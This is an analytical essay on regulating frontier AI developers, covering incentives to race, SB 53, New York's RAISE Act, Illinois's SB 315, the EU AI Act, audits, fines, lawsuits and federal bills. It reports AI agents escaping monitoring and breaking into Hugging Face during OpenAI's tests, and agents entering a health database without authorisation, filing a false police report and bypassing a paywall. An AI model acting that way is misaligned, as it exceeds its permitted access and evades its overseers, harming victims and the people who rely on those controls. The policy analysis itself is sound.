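A new government may repeal laws that the last one passed, but repeal normally requires a public vote in a legislature, while a company can rewrite its policy at a board meeting.

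Developers could instead try to bind one another by contract, but competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, named antitrust among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. So even a private agreement may need the government's permission.

SB 53 holds each company to its own published promises, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) explains. A careful developer therefore carries a heavier legal burden than a careless one, which gives both a reason to promise less. A common minimum standard would remove that incentive.

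### Making restraint pay

Now suppose that a government penalises racing. What matters to a developer is the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty:

payoff from racing = 4 − expected penalty, if the rival holds back

payoff from racing = 1 − expected penalty, if the rival races

Holding back still gives a developer 3 if the other holds back and 0 if the other races. An expected penalty above 1 makes holding back the better choice in both cases. If the government catches half of all violations, the penalty has to be above 2. With a penalty of 3, for example, the expected penalty is 1.5, so racing gives 2.5 or −0.5, which is less than holding back gives in either case. Both developers then hold back, each gets 3, and neither pays the penalty. If the government catches only one violation in ten, the penalty has to be above 10.

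The arithmetic is sound, but actual penalties may be far too small. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. OpenAI spent more than that on research and development computing every two hours, on average, in 2024. The chance of detection may also be low. ARI points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so California must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

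But a penalty only has to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the rule. Publishing a safety document costs very little, so $1 million and some bad press may be enough to make companies do it, but they would be nowhere near enough to make a company delay its best model by six months. To enforce a delay, a government would do better to require approval before release. A company can hardly launch a product for millions of users in secret, so the government would almost certainly detect a violation, and the penalty would be the loss of the market. Requiring approval is much weaker against dangerous work that a company keeps in-house.

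The most common objection is that national laws don't bind foreign rivals. In the illustration, if the government penalises only A, A holds back and gets 0 while B keeps racing and gets 4, which is worse for A than having no rule. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear this outcome with China, whose open-weight models are catching up.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that limits on American developers would slow China as well. Chinese companies would be training on the outputs of less capable American models and would have less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which outsiders can't measure well. The length of the delay also matters. The best open-weight model is only about half a year behind in cyber capabilities, so a few weeks of extra testing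 probably wouldn't change who leads, but a year's halt might. Foreign companies would also have to obey American rules on what they may sell in the United States. These arguments leave open whether rival states would accept limits of their own.

### Whether governments can do it well

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which also has the weakest evidence behind it. If competition is milder than supporters think, a law requiring restraint would be partly unnecessary. But if governments write or enforce the law badly, it won't change the payoffs as intended, and it may stop useful work or reassure people without protecting them.

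A binding reporting law can still leave out a break-in by AI models, as California's SB 53 shows. The law, the first of its kind in the United States, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but a state official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED, the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

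Supporters of regulation blame the compromise that produced SB 53. The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the incident. He may be right, but he is judging his own bill, and nobody can know how the companies would have behaved under it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, warning that it could give the public "a false sense of security", but SB 53, which he signed instead, has some of the same problem.

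Another worry is that early rules will lock in bad standards, because nobody yet knows how to test reliably for dangerous abilities. SB 53 avoids this because it prescribes no particular standards and instead requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, as described in an analysis for the California Assembly while the bill was under discussion. The drawback is that each company largely decides what counts as safe enough.

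Lifland and colleagues face the same trade-off between blunt rules that a government can enforce easily and more precise rules that require a skill in estimating risk that may not exist yet. Their simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving users. An intermediate option would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some minimum time earlier, such as nine months. In theory, they prefer a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors estimating the risk. They admit that this depends on subjective judgement and is therefore more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

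Rules may also favour incumbents, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 does, but a start-up that reaches the frontier will then face the same costs. The large companies' enthusiasm for regulation is a reason to read their proposals carefully, though it doesn't prove the proposals wrong.

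Political institutions are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, and Congress has done little to act on the recommendation since.

Governments sometimes act even without a law designed for the purpose. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about cyberattacks pushed the Trump administration into improvised regulation twice in the summer of 2026, over models from Anthropic and then OpenAI. With a written rule, companies would at least know in advance what they had to do.

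The comparison also has to include how well the companies check themselves. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. A government agency with legal powers to investigate would not have needed to accept those terms, and could have asked the questions OpenAI ruled out even if it knew less about AI than the company does.

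### An industry standards body as a middle course

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a compromise in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He calls for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices securities brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

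The body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyber and biological dangers, attempts to bypass safeguards and signs of deception. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it was developed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary.

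Hassabis wanted a U.S.-led global AI watchdog running by the end of the year and said the other main developers broadly agreed, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A week later, Kahn (2026) reported growing support in *A FINRA for AI?* but questioned whether the idea was any good. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body.

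The proposal addresses some of the doubts about government competence. An industry-funded body could pay for skilled staff and computing power, and revise its tests every few months without waiting for Congress. Federal oversight might also ease the antitrust problem. But the companies would be paying for their own examiner, and in the voluntary stage a developer could still refuse to take part or ignore a bad result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Among other things, someone has to make companies fix the faults that testers find.

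Much therefore depends on the move from voluntary to compulsory review. Hassabis says compulsory review "could quickly follow" once the tests are "effective and robust", but he sets no deadline and doesn't say who would decide whether they are. If the companies had a say, they could keep the voluntary stage going for years, whereas a law could set the date for compulsory review at the start.

Review before release would also miss some dangers that arise during internal testing. OpenAI was still testing one of the models that attacked Hugging Face internally, so a check in the 30 days before its launch would probably have come too late. Hassabis would encourage frontier developers to maintain strong internal cybersecurity, but the compulsory part of his plan applies to deployment.

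## Legal duties to publish, report and be audited

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed binding rules for frontier developers. Each imposes some mix of four duties: publishing a safety framework, following it, reporting serious incidents, and letting an independent auditor check compliance. None requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, a stricter rule that Hassabis eventually wants.

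A published framework lets a regulator compare companies and notice when one lowers its standards, but each company still decides which dangers to measure, where to set the limits and how much protection is enough.

A regulator can enforce a duty to follow the framework, but only with evidence of what happened inside the company, which the framework doesn't provide. Vague drafting also lowers a company's legal risk, because a promise to take appropriate steps is much harder to break than a promise to apply a particular safeguard before release.

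Incident reports show what went wrong, including problems not anticipated in any framework. But the company must first notice the incident and decide whether it meets the legal definition.

An audit lets someone outside the company compare its documents with its practice. If the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass.

### California, New York and Illinois

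After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three experts to help California find another approach. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a policy of "trust but verify". Companies would publish more about their models, and the public could check what they published against evidence from whistleblowers, outside evaluators and reports of actual harm.

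The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It requires a large developer to publish a framework on ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of models that it uses only internally. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to use any.

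The framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

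The duty to report also covers some much smaller harms, down to a single injury. Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

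New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was rather different until the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote it, before it took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment also defined large developers by revenue instead of compute.

New York still goes beyond California in some ways. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and contacts. It must also pay a share of the cost of the new office that will administer the law within the Department of Financial Services. That office can write rules and add reporting requirements, so New York can tighten some duties without new legislation.

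Illinois also requires annual audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (date from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires registration and incident reporting from 1 January 2027. The audits and the duty to publish and follow a framework start a year later.

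A developer that sells its model across the United States will have to comply with all three laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore describes them as a de facto national standard. Congress could still displace (pre-empt) them, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law if it does. The White House has also issued an executive order that aims to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits, as the privacy association IAPP notes. If federal rules are introduced without displacing the state laws, each state will let a developer meet its reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it includes independent audits.

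### The European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts heavier duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant to cover the most capable ones. Under Article 55, they must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, protect the models against attack, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty to reduce risk applies whatever a company has written in its own safety framework. But the Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the company still has to judge when it has done enough.

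A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each covered model. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Europe's definition of a serious incident is also much wider than the American one. It includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

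The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act. The main delay concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, not the duties on the most capable models.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
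|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models, internal risks and incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus registration | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | Attorney general; the new state office for registration |
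| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in New York, plus an annual audit; framework and audit from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | Attorney general; the state emergency agency for registration |
| EU AI Act (new models since August 2025) | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure models, report incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

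The $500 million threshold in the American laws applies to the whole corporate group's revenue in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers below it must still report incidents and publish basic facts about new models. But the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident would face no fine under them.

### A serious incident on a Monday

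Suppose a developer had revenue of $600 million in 2026 and offers its model in all three states and in the EU. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff learn that the model, while running laboratory robots, has ignored commands to stop and seriously injured a technician. This is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so it is a critical safety incident in all three states.

- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the developer must warn a suitable authority, such as the police, if the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All three states have this rule. If staff have already cut the power to the robots, it probably doesn't apply.
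- By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it must report to New York's new office, to the Illinois emergency management agency and to the Illinois attorney general. The Illinois report has to give the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies and a short description.
- By Tuesday 16 March, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.
- The EU's AI Office must hear "without undue delay". If the developer has signed the code, it has 15 days for serious harm to health, so its last day is also 16 March. If the technician had died, it would have had 10 days.

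The public may learn nothing at this stage, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

The reporting deadlines also run from different points. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If engineers saw the logs on Monday but managers didn't reach a conclusion until Friday, the developer could already be late in those two states. None of these states starts the count when a more careful company would have noticed the incident. That gap matters because OpenAI has said it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it.

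Suppose instead that the model breaks into another company's computers and does $5 million of damage but hurts nobody. The harm is far below $1 billion, so the three states would require the developer to report it only if the deception category applied. Signatories of the European code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so a breach by an unreleased model might not be covered.

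The law's exclusion for tests applies only to the deception category, and only to tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. If the models deceived OpenAI in order to escape, the state could at least argue that the company had to report it, though the state would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

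### Do these laws only make pledges enforceable?

Critics can fairly say that SB 53 does little more than make voluntary pledges enforceable. Legislators in California and New York stated in their findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, and a company can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would have been lawful under that rule even if the promise had been part of its legally binding framework.

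The description is mostly right for the framework duty, but a company must now have a framework and either follow it or revise it.

Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. In New York and Illinois, they need the state's agreement to use a different schedule. These summaries could give officials some warning about models that have not been released to the public.

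SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. A court can quickly order a company to stop retaliating against them. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Companies also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban extends beyond the framework, so it could apply to a blog post or a speech about a voluntary pledge. A company has a defence if it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. It therefore doesn't violate the ban by later breaking a promise it made sincerely, but it might if it claims to be keeping a promise while breaking it.

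Illinois's SB 315 departs furthest from the voluntary pledges. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes it as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

### What an audit can establish

Under the Illinois law, the auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses the developer's internal controls, but doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, by contrast, METR judged whether the company's argument was good enough.

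A compliance audit can still reveal whether a company does what it publicly claims. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored weeks of signs that its agents had escaped. An auditor with access to the monitoring logs could have compared that assurance with what staff did, but could not have predicted with much confidence how a future model would behave.

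The text of the Illinois law gives auditors fairly good access. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions would make leaks less likely but would make complicated claims harder to check.

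The state may learn less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the emergency agency. Officials can ask for access to the report itself, but the text allows redactions there too, for trade secrets, security and other reasons. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public disclosure, which suggests that legislators expected officials to get some of them. A dispute over whether officials can see unredacted reports seems likely.

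The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient, and the law's audit rules don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose stronger protections in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They call for standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business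 from an audit requirement, but this conflict of interest is less worrying because their proposals would also restrict those organisations.

They divide audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the next, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines the whole organisation. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. So an Illinois audit in 2028 may catch carelessness and contradictions, but a determined company could probably still mislead its auditor unless the methods improve a great deal.

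Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as models change, and they want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Illinois requires one audit a year, which is probably often enough to check how a company makes decisions but not nearly often enough to check each model.

### Fines and revenue

The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is about 0.17% of a year's revenue for the developer with $600 million in revenue, and 0.01% for one with $10 billion.

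Penalties for separate violations can add up. Suppose the first developer misses all its state deadlines after the laboratory accident and also ignores the incident plan in its framework. California could seek $2 million. New York could seek $4 million if it treated one of the two breaches as a subsequent violation. Illinois could seek $1 million for the missing report, since its framework duty won't have started by then. The total would be $7 million, or about 1.2% of the developer's annual revenue, which it would notice but could easily survive.

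Earlier versions of both bills set much higher maximum penalties. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly analysis. New York's original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts, according to IAPP.

A fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company. The EU's 3% would be $18 million for the developer in the example, or slightly more if the €15 million alternative is higher, and $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue. The California Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed state ballot initiative with fines that start at 5% of revenue and rise to 100% if a company leaves a violation uncorrected for long enough. Fines of that size could change a company's decision about releasing a model. They would also make the regulator's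 mistakes far more expensive, which is a good reason to combine them with clearer rules than a duty to follow whatever the company has written.

### Accusations and lawsuits so far

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore perhaps the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first public accusation under SB 53 to attract wide attention, and Fortune (2026) reported that the case could become the law's first test. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law.

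The larger cases have relied on older laws rather than frontier AI laws. On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT, citing consumer protection law, negligence, fraud and public nuisance, among other grounds. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation.

California took a similar route over the Hugging Face attack in November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators. The front page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties,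 and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and then tested them in a flawed environment. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

The choice of older laws over SB 53 makes sense. Under SB 53, the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, and an official had already said that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. Under the older laws, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works. SB 53 could still matter, because California's unfair competition law lets plaintiffs base claims on breaches of other statutes.

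Four days before Bonta announced the state's case, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other recent incidents in which AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database without authorisation, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. As the plaintiffs describe them, none of these incidents killed or injured anyone or came close to causing $1 billion in damage, so the state reporting laws probably would not have required companies to report any of them.

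The New York and Illinois laws explicitly create no right for private parties to sue. California's SB 53 gives the attorney general exclusive power only over fines, which may leave private groups more room to use the law indirectly. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that advocacy groups are asking a court to halt the development of new models, which goes far beyond compliance with SB 53. To grant that request, a judge would have to decide how safe a frontier model must be before work on it can continue, and SB 53 contains no such standard.

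## Government power to test, correct or stop a model

A legislature could let officials, rather than judges, decide whether to test, correct or stop a model. These powers could range from a right to examine models to control over how fast the whole industry improves them. They differ most in what officials and developers each have to prove.

| Power | What the government can do | Who must prove what | When |
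|---|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | Examine a model | Nobody has to prove that it is safe or unsafe; the developer only has to hand it over | Before release |
| Corrective order | Make a developer fix a particular fault | The government, or an assessor it trusts, must show the fault | After an assessment or an incident |
| Emergency stop | Suspend training, release or internal use | The government must show a grave and immediate danger | At any time |
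| Licence | Forbid an activity until it gives permission | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | Before the activity begins |
| Limit on pace | Restrict how fast all covered developers improve their models | The government justifies the limit once; each developer then shows that it is keeping to it | Continuously |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is for frontier models. In October METR guessed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but found that the company's case fell far short of ruling out misalignment. A government with only an emergency power would have had no grounds to act on that review. A regulator that required confident proof of safety before granting a licence would probably have refused Anthropic one.

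### Testing before release

Under Executive Order 14409, companies may voluntarily give the US government access to frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has tried twice to make access compulsory.

Warner's first attempt was the Secure AI Development Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before release. A developer that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). But the NSA could not block the release or make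 the developer fix anything. It would share guidance and leave the company to act on it. King & Spalding call this arrangement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

Access without a veto still has some value. If officials learn that a model can find security flaws in widely used software, they can try to get the flaws patched before the public gets the model. But access also creates a second copy of the weights that thieves could target, held by an agency that has its own uses for hacking tools.

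The bill text published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Because this definition depends on abilities, it won't go out of date as training gets cheaper, but a developer may not know whether it applies until somebody has tested the model.

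Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would require access 45 days before release. On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The result is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary vote would have gone.

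A 45-day wait is a greater burden on developers than a 21-day one. It is about a quarter of the roughly six-month lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones in cyber capabilities. A developer could shorten the delay by submitting a nearly finished model while it prepared the launch, but officials would then be testing a slightly different model from the one released.

### Corrections and emergency orders

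The main House proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on 4 June. Its duties for frontier developers resembled those in the state laws. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, and violations of the bill's safety requirements would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

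Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced a shorter, stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act. It became H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its heaviest regular duties would fall on "very large" developers, which over the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, to judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

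The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out what happens when the verifier finds a problem:

1. The verifier reports its findings and recommends corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the developer states in writing what it has done or will do.
3. Within another 7 days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion.

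This procedure falls a little short of a corrective order. The developer must respond to each recommendation, and the government learns whether the response satisfied the verifier, but neither step itself requires the developer to make the correction. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time to check whether the developer has made it.

Unlike the state laws, the bill sets a safety standard. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Suppose a model has anticipated benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so on this definition alone the model would pass, even if a cheap precaution could halve the risk. The comparison also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so large benefits to customers and shareholders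 could justify a risk to people who don't benefit.

If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, in whole or in part. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding. A provisional order followed directly by a final one would last about four and a half months without renewal.

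The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. OpenAI spent more than that per day on computing for research and development in 2024, so the criminal penalties for wilful violations are probably the stronger deterrent.

The Secretary can issue emergency orders to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The higher tiers depend on revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would avoid the audits and the verifier, but the Secretary could still order it to stop. Emergency orders also cover internal use, which Warner's pre-release tests would miss.

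Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The two bills complement each other fairly well, because a developer can obey an order to stop only if it has the means to do so. However, a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

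### Power to block a release

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill closer to a licensing system. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

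A power to block differs from a licence because the developer could release the model if officials did nothing, whereas under a licence it would have to wait. How much this matters in practice depends on how long officials have to act and how much evidence a court demands from them. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and no text was public in mid-September.

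House members were still working on alternatives in the autumn. By 19 November, Trahan had proposed revisions, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had an outline for a SAFE AI Act. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

### Slowing development within one country

The powers in these bills all apply to particular models or developers. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, propose four ways to slow frontier AI development across the United States. They wrote the proposals in about a week, after the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and call them tentative. They would start with the options that are easiest to enforce and move towards those that would work better if done well.

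The temporary pause, which would also apply to models that a company uses only internally, is the simplest to check. If every chip has to serve customers, any training run an auditor finds is a violation. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce rules that let training resume.

The next option requires developers to reserve minimum shares of their compute for particular uses. A developer might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work, and publish all the code and results from that safety work, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project counted as safety research, because a company has little reason to pursue a secret advantage if it must publish the results.

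These two shares leave 5% for everything else, including new training runs, experiments and safety work that the company keeps private. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the split would have been:

- 1.22 million for customers
- 435,000 for published safety work
- 87,000 for everything else

The last share is a tenth of what OpenAI used for research and development in 2025, which was about half its compute. Even so, 87,000 H100-equivalents running at 30% of their rated speed could repeat the training of Grok 4 in just under four months if OpenAI used them for nothing else. If the final training run got only a tenth of them, roughly the share such runs had of research and development spending in 2024, it would take about three years. The rule would therefore slow a company mainly by making it choose between experiments and final training runs.

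A fixed percentage also becomes a looser limit as companies buy more chips, because a company that doubles its hardware doubles the computing power in its 5%. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure how capable frontier models are and adjust the shares accordingly. A developer might also sell cheap access to a friendly company that does AI research and count it as serving a customer, so auditors would have to check who the customers are.

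Instead of setting shares, the government could set a minimum age for models that automate AI research. With a nine-month wait, a model that finished training on 1 March 2027 could not help build its successors until 1 December. This would slow the feedback loop in which better models speed up the development of even better ones. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its aims. Auditors would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, which could be difficult at a company whose product is AI.

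The last option, a limit on risk as judged by outside assessors, gives companies the best incentives. A company would gain by choosing a safer method even if that method were ten times less efficient, and it could move faster when it had strong evidence of safety. But the suggested limit of 1% existential risk per month would allow a risk of about 11% over a year, or about 45% if five developers each ran at that limit and their risks were independent.

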